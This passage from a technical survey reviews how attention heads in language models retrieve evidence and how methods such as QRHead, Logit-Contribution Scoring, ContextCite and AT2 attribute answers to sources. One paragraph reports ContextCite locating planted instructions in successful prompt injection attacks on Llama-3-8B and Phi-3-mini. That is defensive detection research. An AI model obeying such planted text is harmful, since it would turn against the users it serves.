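A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 trials per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) also averages the score over test instances.

Heads with an average score above 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. They made up 3 to 6% of the heads in every model, while 45 to 73% of heads never copied anything. The correlation between the scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions was above 0.8, so a list of heads made for one version is probably still useful for another. The correlation between model families was below 0.1.

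Masking the 50 heads with the highest scores brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less harm. With only some of the retrieval heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them masked, its answer was false, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking hardly affected performance on questions that the model answered directly from memory.

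The copy score does not increase when a head attends to a passage that the model then paraphrases. It also uses only the head's most attended token, which in many heads is an attention sink. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the sink and 0.3 on the right token therefore scores zero, even though few heads put that much on the right token.

### Heads that attend from the question to the evidence

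Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement to copy. Their detector, QRHead, measures how much attention the tokens of the question $q$ give to the passages $D^*$ that annotators marked as relevant:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{j \in q} \sum_{i \in D^*} a_h(i, j)$$

The detector averages this score over a set of examples. It requires the location of the evidence in each example, but not an answer. Zhang and colleagues used either 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test about long chat histories, or 128 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. *DySCO* (2026), which builds on these heads, describes keeping the top 1 to 2% of a model's heads as typical.

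When Zhang and colleagues removed the top 32 of these heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 copy heads did much less damage, even though needle tests had selected them. The two lists shared eight heads, whereas two random lists of 32 would share one on average, and the top-64 lists had half their heads in common. Zhang and colleagues take the limited overlap between the top-32 lists as a sign of distinct roles, but the detectors evidently find related heads and rank their strength differently.

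They also used the attention of selected heads to rank passages, which is closer to attribution. The table compares ways of choosing the heads. BEIR is a collection of search tasks, and its scores measure how well the top ten results are ordered. The LongMemEval scores are the percentage of relevant chat messages retrieved.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
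|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 by copy score, needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 by QRscore, needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| 16 by QRscore, Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| 16 by QRscore, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Selecting heads clearly works better than using all of them. The gap for Llama on LongMemEval may be smaller than it looks, because the paper elsewhere gives 78.2 for what appears to be the same all-heads baseline. The gap is much larger in Llama-3.1-70B, where in-context re-ranking with all heads retrieved 45.6% of the relevant messages and 32 selected heads retrieved 77.5%.

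Most of QRHead's advantage over the copy score comes from its formula. Replacing needle tests with real questions adds less, and on LongMemEval it mainly helps when the questions come from LongMemEval itself. Heads selected on Natural Questions scored only 0.5 points higher on LongMemEval than heads selected with the same formula on needle tests. The choice of individual examples mattered little. Three separate samples of 128 questions shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads, and the resulting BEIR scores differed by at most 0.3 points.

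A head can get a high QRscore without responding to the question. A planted sentence usually stands out from the surrounding text, so a head that attends to anything unusual will attend to it. Suppose one head gives the planted sentence 0.30 of its attention when the prompt contains the real question and 0.28 when it contains an uninformative one, while another head gives it 0.20 and 0.02. The first head gets the higher QRscore, but only the second seems to attend to the sentence because it answers the question.

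Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, correct for this by subtracting the attention under an uninformative question. Write $u_h^{(n)}$ for the QRscore of head $h$ on example $n$ and $u_h^{(n,\varnothing)}$ for its score on the same context with the uninformative question. The calibrated score over $N$ examples is

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( u_h^{(n)} - u_h^{(n,\varnothing)} \Big)$$

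In-context re-ranking does the same subtraction for documents. Zhang and colleagues also do it when they rank passages, but not when they choose heads. The two head scores would rank the same heads highest if every head had the same baseline, which is unlikely because heads differ so much in their attention to sinks.

The "MLLM" in the title stands for multimodal large language model, one that also processes images, video or sound. Besides text, the selection data included videos in which a voice reads out a six-digit number or a banner displays it for one second, with the question "What is the secret number?". Mostly the same heads handled both versions. In eight models, 69 to 83% of the top 5% of heads for the spoken number were also in the top 5% for the displayed one. Scores for finding natural images correlated less well with those for spoken numbers, so the type of content to be found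 seems to matter more than whether it is audio or visual.

Wang and colleagues used a better control in their ablation test than the earlier detectors had, because they removed as many random heads from each layer as there were retrieval heads in that layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top 5% of heads lowered the share of correctly reported spoken numbers from 98.3% to 0, while removing the matched random heads left it at 96.9%. The 14 heads that ranked highly for both spoken and displayed numbers do more than look up planted numbers, since removing them also lowered the model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, by 22.3 points more than removing matched random heads did.

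Wang and colleagues also ranked document pages by the attention they received from 16 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B. The top-ranked page was correct for 56.5% of questions, compared with 38.0% when they used 16 random heads.

### Heads found by changing the computation

A head can attend to the evidence without affecting the answer. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, started from effects on the answer instead. They looked for a circuit, a set of components inside the model that together perform a task, for answering questions with words from a given text.

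To make sure that the answer came from the text, they took 1,000 factual questions, had a language model write a text for each, and replaced the true answer. For example, one text put the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so a model that answered "New York" must have used the text. They also made a corrupted version of each example, with an unrelated subject and answer. Then they ran the model on both versions and copied the output of one component from the corrupted run into the normal one, a technique called activation patching. The score of component $g$ is

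$$\text{score}(g) = 1 - p_{g,\,\text{patched}}(\text{answer})$$

averaged over the examples. A score near 1 means that the model almost never gives the answer once the component carries the wrong information. Basu and colleagues added components in order of their scores until patching them all together had a large enough effect. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, ten attention heads were enough for a combined score above 0.95. When the model answered from memory, it took more than 30 heads to reach a fairly high score, and few of them were the same. Ablating the circuit for answering from the text also lowered accuracy on three ordinary question-answering datasets, by more than ablating random components did.

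A few heads in this circuit concentrate on the answer in the text, while others attend strongly to it but also spread their attention over unrelated tokens. Basu and colleagues' attribution method, AttnAttrib, therefore uses a single head from the circuit, one whose attention over the text has low entropy. For each token of the answer, the method finds the token in the text that the head attends to most and selects the sentence containing it. It then ranks the selected sentences by that token's attention weight.

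AttnAttrib identified the annotated source more often than four other methods: two ways of asking the model for its source, a comparison of sentence embeddings, and gradients. For longer answers, removing the sentences it ranked highest also changed the answer's log-probability more than removing those the other methods chose. These results support using the single head, but the baselines didn't include average attention or a low-entropy head from outside the circuit, so we can't tell how much the search for a circuit contributed.

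A more serious problem appeared when the model ignored the text and answered from memory. Basu and colleagues produced such cases by replacing the answer in the text with something unsuitable, such as a dash. The attribution head still attended strongly to the replacement, although the model hadn't used it. When they increased the attention on that spot in the circuit's top attention layers, the model switched to the text's answer in 92% of cases. The head is therefore useful for steering a model back to its document, but its attention weights don't show whether the model used the document.

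van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study a different decision, whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a numbered citation after an answer. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of an opening bracket, which would start a citation, minus the logit of a full stop. Their score is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that a patch restores:

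$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}{\Delta_{\text{relevant}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 alone removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. But no head could produce a citation alone. Copying one head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant one typically restored only 10 to 30% of the difference. This pattern makes sense if the model cites only when several conditions all hold, since breaking any one of them prevents the citation.

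One of these conditions appears to be that the document and the question mention the same thing. For the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", van Dort and Heuss patched the internal vector at "Uganda" in the question. This alone restored or broke the citation, although the question was worded the same in both runs. The vector at the answer mattered less. They suggest that a name-matching shortcut may determine whether the model cites, separately from how it found the answer. They patched only examples with a single sentence template, so the circuit may differ for more varied questions. Still, increasing the output of the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations.

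### Heads that write towards the answer

A head needs both to read from the right place and to write something useful. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) argues that detectors based on attention check only where a head reads. This matters least in literal retrieval, where the head attends to the token that the model is about to produce. In non-literal retrieval, the model must work out the answer from the meaning of the text. For example, if a sentence connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and the question is who has been to France, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while writing "Yuki" into the residual stream.

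Logit-Contribution Scoring measures what the head writes. A model computes the logit of a possible next token $y$ as the dot product of its final vector with a vector $u_y$ that belongs to that token. A head's direct contribution to the logit is therefore the dot product of its output with $u_y$. The part that comes from token $j$, when the model is at position $i$, is

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\; u_y \cdot f(x_j)$$

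where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector, as in norm-based analysis. The paper illustrates the difference with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki":

| | Attention weight | Contribution $\phi_j$ to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

A detector based on attention selects head A, which writes nothing in the direction of the answer. Logit-Contribution Scoring selects head B. Grad-ELLM scores tokens with a similar calculation, but it replaces $u_y$ with a gradient, so it includes effects that pass through later layers.

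Some heads raise the logit of the answer regardless of what they attend to, perhaps because it is a common word. To exclude them, the method compares the needle with the rest of the context. If the needle $K$ has $|K|$ tokens and the context has $n$, the score for one answer token is

$$S = \sum_{j \in K} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|K|}{n - |K|} \sum_{j \notin K} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the context down to the length of the needle. In the paper's illustration, a needle of 12 tokens in a context of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled down, 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the score is 4.47. A high score therefore means that, for that head, the needle contributes more per token than the rest of the context, although the rest can still contribute more in total, as it does here.

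The method averages $S$ over all correct answer tokens in trials that the model got mostly right. The selection data came from NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack test whose questions share no words with the needle. The contexts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

For the ablation test, Gema and colleagues replaced a head's query with its average over 50 trials. The head could then no longer adjust its attention to the question, but its values and output matrix stayed the same. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones in 800 other trials with ROUGE-L, which is 1 for a perfect match. The results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all its heads intact, were as follows:

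| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy score, ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In the other five models, which have 12 to 32 billion parameters, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads also brought the score to nearly zero, except in Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077.

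The copy score was a weak baseline on this test. The highest copy score of any head was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the attended token and the answer, but part of it could come from how the score is calculated. Copying is possible in this test, because the model can only have learned Yuki's name from the text. But if Gema and colleagues divided by the length of the needle, as Wu and colleagues did, a head that copied the one-word answer "Yuki" perfectly from a 12-token needle would score only 0.08.

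QRHead was not among the baselines, but Gema and colleagues ran an attention-only control that uses the same formula with $a_{ij}$ in place of $\phi_j$. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the control's top 50 heads lowered the score to 0.148. About half of the advantage over the best copy-score baseline therefore comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the other half from accounting for what the head writes. In Qwen3-32B, ablating the control's heads lowered the score only to 0.346, compared with 0.077 for the full method. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

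In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control did better than the full method. Ablating the control's top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method's top 20. This may be because $\phi_j$ counts only a head's direct effect on the logit, and later layers can strengthen, cancel or transform the head's output. Gema and colleagues tried correcting for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map from each layer to the output. It closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads but gave worse results when they ablated only the top few. They leave the exception partly unexplained, because a linear map can't capture what the feed-forward layers do.

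The method picks heads that raise the logit of the answer, so removing them is bound to lower that logit. To check whether this alone explains the ablation result, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer but mostly from outside the needle. This did no more harm than ablating random heads. Ablating the top heads also left arithmetic and factual questions without a context almost unaffected, so these heads aren't important for every task.

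The results on other long-context tasks were less consistent. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads from Logit-Contribution Scoring lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking where objects move in a story. But across six models and both tasks, ablating the method's top heads did the most damage in only six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, ablating copy heads did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo. In five of the six models, ablating the method's top heads also damaged literal retrieval, though less severely, so the method doesn't find only non-literal heads.

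### Heads that match words

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, looked more closely at what selected heads respond to. HeadMem is a memory for long documents. It stores compressed keys from a few heads before anyone asks a question, and later uses them to choose 2,048 tokens for the model to reread. Its detector resembles QRHead's, but it counts only attention to the answer's own tokens. It also reads the question separately from the document:

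$$m(h) = \operatorname{average}\left( \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{j \in q} \sum_{t \in A} \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left( \frac{q_j \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_k}} \right) \right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of answer tokens in the document, $q_j$ is the head's query at question token $j$, and the average is over 80 questions from five kinds of task. HeadMem keeps the top 16 heads. With documents of 128,000 tokens, the heads chosen in Llama-3.1-8B included the answer in the 2,048 tokens for 80.9% of development questions. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, did so for 69.3%.

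These heads largely match words in the question with words in the document. When a token in the question also occurred in the document, the selected heads in Llama gave 8.99% of that token's attention to the tokens right after those occurrences, compared with 0.38% for the other heads. Heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it are called induction heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads attended to the matching token itself.

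Matching words fails when the evidence forms a chain. Suppose a document contains the statements "A = 7301", "B = A" and "C = B" in different places, and the question asks which variables equal 7301. Only the first statement contains the number, so matching words doesn't lead to the others. In tests with chains of five statements, HeadMem's selection never included all five. Llama's score at 128,000 tokens was 35.8, and it rose to 98.8 when Ma and colleagues forced all five statements into the selection, so the model could evidently follow the chain when it received all of it. The limitation comes partly from HeadMem's design, in which the model processes the question without the document and so can't identify "A" as something to search for. A model that processes both together can find "A" first and then search for it.

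Ma and colleagues' results on NoLiMa show that their heads can find some evidence that shares no token with the question, although they conclude that the heads miss such evidence. At 8,000 tokens, Llama scored 34.8 with HeadMem, 9.0 with BM25, and 31.7 when it read the whole text. A head compares vectors that already contain some of the information the model has learned about a word, so "France" and "Eiffel Tower" can match to some degree. HeadMem's score fell as the text got longer, to 5.5 at 128,000 tokens. Its heads are therefore most reliable when the question repeats a name or phrase from the evidence, and less reliable when the link is an association or an intermediate step.

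Masking the 16 heads lowered Llama's score on documents of 32,000 tokens from 82.5 to 54.4, even though the model could now read the whole document with the question. Masking random sets of 16 heads from the same layers lowered it to a median of 79.3. When 64 heads were masked, the score was 7.1 for the selected heads and 48.2 for random ones. Removing any 64 heads from these layers does a lot of damage, so a large drop is meaningful only when compared with the drop from masking the same number of random heads in the same layers. Wu et al. and Gema et al. compared their heads with random ones but didn't match the layers, so some of the drop they attribute to lost retrieval may be general damage.

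### Important heads and good pointers

A head can be essential for finding evidence without attending to it. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next. This earlier head attends to the previous token whatever the text is about. Removing it would stop the induction head from finding anything, so it would appear important in an ablation test. But its attention weights only show which token came before, so they don't help identify a source.

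The head that van Dort and Heuss found in layer 15 may be a similar case. Their test shows that the model needs this head to produce a citation, but not that the head attends to the sentence that supports the answer. The head might, for instance, pass on the result of the check for matching names. In Basu and colleagues' experiments, the circuit heads with spread-out attention also matter for the answer, but their largest weights can fall on unrelated words.

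The opposite can also happen. If ten heads all attend to the right sentence and write the same thing, removing any one of them changes little, though each would be a good pointer to that sentence. Gema and colleagues patched the heads of Qwen3-8B one at a time, and only two of the ten with the largest effects were also in the top ten of Logit-Contribution Scoring. In Gemma-3-12B, three were. They therefore describe their top heads as important collectively rather than individually. Ablating 50 heads would have nearly the same result if only 20 of them caused the effect, and averaging the attention of all 50 would then include 30 heads that add only noise.

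How a selected head is used to rank passages also matters. In the example with Yuki, Logit-Contribution Scoring chooses head B because of what the head writes, but the head gives "Eiffel Tower" only 0.08 of its attention, so a ranking by attention weight could put a different passage first. Ranking passages by $\phi_j$, the quantity that selected the head, would be more consistent, but Gema and colleagues tested their heads only by ablation and didn't use them to rank sources.

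For attribution, removing the sources that a head ranks highest is a more relevant test than removing the head. Basu and colleagues did this for long answers. Zhang and colleagues instead compared rankings with relevance labels, which measure whether a source supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer. One can also use removal to select heads, by learning a weight for each head so that their combined attention predicts the effects of removing text.

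## Learning how much to trust each head

Detectors for retrieval heads produce a list of heads, which usually count equally in the ranking of sources. AT2 takes the more precise approach of learning a separate coefficient for each head, based on how well that head's attention predicts the effects of removing text. It grew out of ContextCite, which measures influence by ablation and doesn't use attention.

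### Fitting a linear model to one answer

ContextCite starts from an answer that the model has already written. It draws a random subset of the context's sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and has the model compute the probability $p$ of the same answer from that subset. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a linear model:

$$\ln \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

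Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the coefficient $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than a probability because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes large coefficients and sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The two highest-scoring sentences got 58.1 and 33.9, and the next got 3.1. Removing both of the top sentences changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, as the linear model assumes.

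The approach works because most statements depend on few sentences. When Llama-3-8B answered questions from Natural Questions about Wikipedia articles averaging 103 sentences, 95% of its statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For summaries of news articles, the figure was 11. The number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

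With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, a comparison of sentence embeddings, and removing one sentence at a time. This held on three datasets and for both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Average attention did well on Llama but poorly on Phi, perhaps because useful heads make up a larger part of the average in Llama. Attention rollout was worse than average attention.

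ContextCite also identified planted instructions. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text scored highest. For Phi-3-mini, it scored highest in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks generated by an optimization program.

The main drawback is that attributing an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it. The ablations can run in parallel, and one set works for every sentence of the answer, but each new answer needs its own set.

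### One coefficient per head

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, replaces the separate fit for each answer with a single set of coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn in advance for a given model. The score of a source $s$ is

$$\text{score}_\theta(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \left( \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|Y|} \sum_{i \in s} a_{\ell h}(i, j) \right)$$

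The part in parentheses is one head's attention to the source, averaged over the output tokens. Training starts with every $\theta_{\ell h}$ at the same positive value, so sources are initially ranked by average attention. Training can make a head's coefficient negative, and attention from that head then lowers a source's score.

Training works as follows:

1. The model writes answers to a set of training prompts, and AT2 records the attention weights from one sentence of each answer to every token of the context.
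2. An attention mask hides each context token with probability one half, and the model recomputes the probability of that sentence. This happens 32 times per example, with different tokens hidden each time.
3. For each ablation, AT2 adds up the scores of the tokens that remain visible. The sum is its prediction.
4. An optimizer adjusts the coefficients to make the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the actual log-odds.

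With $n$ examples, the loss is the negative average correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{e=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{k}\Big( \sum_{s \text{ visible in } k} \text{score}_\theta(s),\ \ln \frac{p_k}{1 - p_k} \Big)$$

where $k$ runs over the 32 ablations of example $e$. The attention weights always come from the run with the complete text. The ablated runs only provide the values to predict.

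Pearson correlation ignores scale, so examples with large swings in log-odds don't dominate training. But this also means the size of a score has no fixed meaning. Doubling every coefficient leaves the loss unchanged, and an example where removing text barely changes the log-odds counts as much as one where it changes them a lot. A high AT2 score therefore indicates that a source mattered more than the other sources, though it may still have mattered very little.

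Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite would use as many passes to attribute 2,000 answers, so AT2 requires less computation overall when there are more answers than that to attribute.

### An example with two heads

Suppose a model reads three lines from a ferry company's website: a sentence giving the crossing time, a sentence advising passengers to allow most of an hour, and the page heading. When asked how long the crossing takes, it answers "40 minutes". With none of the lines, the log-odds of this answer are −2. The first sentence adds 3, the second adds 1 and the heading adds nothing. The answer's probability is therefore 0.88 with all three lines, 0.27 without the crossing time, 0.73 without the advice and 0.88 without the heading.

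| Source | Head A | Head B | Average attention | A − 0.1 × B | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.295 | 3 |
| Advice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Heading | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.330 | 0.000 | 0 |

Average attention ranks the heading first. Across the eight possible ablations, its predictions correlate at only 0.50 with the actual log-odds. Using head A alone raises the correlation to 0.98, and subtracting a tenth of head B's attention raises it above 0.999. Training would therefore give head A a large positive coefficient and head B a small negative one. The negative coefficient helps because head A also gives the heading a little attention, which subtracting some of head B's attention can cancel. Calibration with an empty question makes a similar correction but requires an extra run of the model.

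AT2 then applies the same coefficients to a new page. Suppose head A gives three new sources attention weights of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.08, while head B gives them 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. Average attention ranks the first source highest, at 0.225, and the second source next, at 0.175. With the learned coefficients, the three sources score 0.01, 0.24 and 0.07, so the second ranks highest. The new ranking is better only if head A still attends to the text that matters.

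Real heads can differ just as clearly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini a report on a football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three field goal distances that appeared in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. The token with the highest average attention had no obvious connection to the answer.

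### Results and choice of training data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets: news summaries from CNN DailyMail, and questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS, with both single tokens and whole sentences as sources. Averaged over the datasets, AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style fit with many ablations, even for Phi, where average attention again did badly.

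The result for sentences is more impressive, because matching *ContextCite* is easier at the level of tokens. A context contains far more tokens than sentences, so even 256 ablations provide little data for estimating the effect of each token. In the earlier *ContextCite* experiments, a fit with single words as sources also predicted ablations less accurately.

AT2 did about as well when trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, as when trained on the dataset used for the test. This suggests that mostly the same heads are useful for summarizing an article and answering questions about it. But all four datasets contain ordinary questions and articles, so the coefficients may transfer less well to other material, such as the false passages that Wang and colleagues planted.

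The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi but spread across all the layers of Llama. This fits with average attention working better on Llama, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test the connection.

Cohen-Wang's software package *AT2* includes ready-made coefficients for several models, including Phi-4-mini, so anyone who uses one of these models can skip the training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues haven't revised the paper since April 2025, so its results cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

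### Attributing an answer to written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AT2 can treat each sentence of that reasoning as a source and score its influence on the final answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, using questions about short passages (DROP) and survey questions about world affairs. They used AGIEval, a collection of exam problems, as general training data. AT2 again did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as a separate fit for each answer.

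These scores trace the answer back by only one step. The ContextCite paper illustrates this with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the birth date from the document may barely change the probability of the age while that sentence is still in the response. Written reasoning often restates the facts the answer needs, so it raises the same problem that Tang and colleagues found with AI agents' summaries. A high score for a reasoning sentence shows only that the final answer depends on that text, not that the reasoning is sound.

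### Pruning the context

Language models often answer better when a prompt contains less irrelevant text, and attribution can help select what to keep. The model answers once, an attribution method scores the passages, and the model answers again with only the few highest-scoring passages.

Llama-3-8B's F1 score on HotpotQA rose by about 3% when the context was pruned to the documents containing ContextCite's four highest-scoring sentences. Keeping only the document with the top sentence lowered the score by about 1%, probably because HotpotQA questions require two documents. On Natural Questions, the best setting raised the score by just over 1%.

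Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with AT2 on 4,000 questions, after training the coefficients on HotpotQA. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a separate fit based on 32 ablations. A model given only the two relevant passages still did much better than one given the whole context, so identifying those passages can greatly improve the answers.

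Pruning can improve answers even though the scores explain the original answer, which may be wrong. If the model relied on the wrong passage, a faithful attribution will keep that passage. The ContextCite paper suggests that pruning helps when the model found the right passage but misread it because of the surrounding text. Better answers after pruning are therefore only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that ignored the original answer and picked passages relevant to the question could improve the answers even more.

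### Getting the attention weights

AT2 takes little compute only if the attention weights are available, but fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute them in small blocks and never store the full matrix. Storing all the weights would be impractical for long texts. For Llama-3.1-8B and a context of 10,000 tokens, the weights among the context tokens alone would take about 100 gigabytes at two bytes each.

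AT2 needs only a small part of the attention weights, those from the answer to the context. For an answer of 20 tokens, they take up about 0.4 gigabytes. A program can recompute them from each layer's hidden vectors if it saved those vectors while the model was running. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing the weights and applying the coefficients took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. Saving the vectors takes no extra computation, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as free, but the vectors take up about 2.6 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 tokens.

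### What a linear score can't express

A linear score adds up the effects of sources as if they were independent. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 2 when the model has enough information and −2 when it doesn't. A linear fit to random ablations gives each of two sentences a coefficient of 2, whether either sentence is enough or both are required. Yet removing one sentence from the full context leaves the log-odds at 2 if either is enough and lowers them to −2 if both are required.

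Repetition makes coefficients shrink quickly. When $m$ sentences each suffice, any one of them matters only in ablations that remove all the others, so its coefficient is $4/2^{m-1}$. This is 4 for a single sentence but 0.25 for each of five. On average, only one in a set of 32 ablations removes all five, so chance has a large effect on the fitted values. This may partly explain why ContextCite often missed some of the five texts that Wang and colleagues planted.

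AT2 also adds up scores, but it doesn't have to detect each copy's effect in the new example. If five copies share a head's attention equally, each gets a fifth of the total, which may still be far more than an irrelevant sentence gets. AT2's scores can therefore be more useful for finding an attack than the ablation effects it learned to predict.

AT2 also inherits a problem that Serrano and Smith suspected in classifiers. Attention may be high on tokens that support options the model didn't choose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". If the model outputs "cat", tokens that favor "dog" may still get high scores, although removing them would make "cat" more likely.

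### The same coefficients for every input

AT2 multiplies a head's attention by the same coefficient in every document, even though a head that finds the answer in one document may attend to punctuation in another. The coefficient can correct for a head whose value vectors are short on average, but not for differences between tokens. An attention sink with a near-zero value vector therefore gets the same credit as a word with a long one when their attention weights are equal.

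Coefficients that balance the heads well at one context length may also not do so at another, because dispersed heads lose attention on the relevant tokens faster than sharp heads do as a text grows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the general version for context attribution on prompts of at most 10,000 characters, and their Natural Questions contexts had at most 20,000 characters, or very roughly 5,000 tokens. Their results don't show that the coefficients work at 100,000 tokens, where better attribution would be most valuable.

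### Training and testing on similar ablations

AT2 learns to predict the effects of random ablations, and the LDS measures how well it does so. A high LDS confirms that the coefficients work on new examples, but it can't reveal a flaw in the ablations. Random ablations remove about half the sources, so a HotpotQA context of 42 sentences has about 21 left. The model may then rely on a sentence that it would ignore with the full context. The top-5 drop is closer to normal use because it leaves most of the text in place.

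Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. The ContextCite paper gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. If the answer then changed, ContextCite would attribute the change to the missing sentence, even if the cause was the new meaning of "He."

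Two groups have tested whether ablation can distinguish answers based on the context from those the model already knew. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Trinh and colleagues found areas of about 0.5 for every method they tested, on both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. ContextCite still had the highest LDS for both models on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, so its scores can predict the effects of ablations well even when they can't be used to tell where the knowledge came from.

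*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports similar results for answers based on retrieved passages:

| Method | Models | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 ablations per claim | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.507 |
| Removing one passage | Six models | 0.541 to 0.667 |
| Removing the whole context | Six models | 0.619 to 0.751 |

The ContextCite figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0.413 to 0.605. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory.

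If relying on a passage means that removing it would change the answer, then a passage the model could do without should get a low score. But if the model reads a date from a passage when it could also have recalled the date from memory, ablation misses that the model used the passage. AT2 is unlikely to fix this, because it is trained on the same kind of measurement and its loss ignores the size of the effects.

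### A successor that looks for evidence

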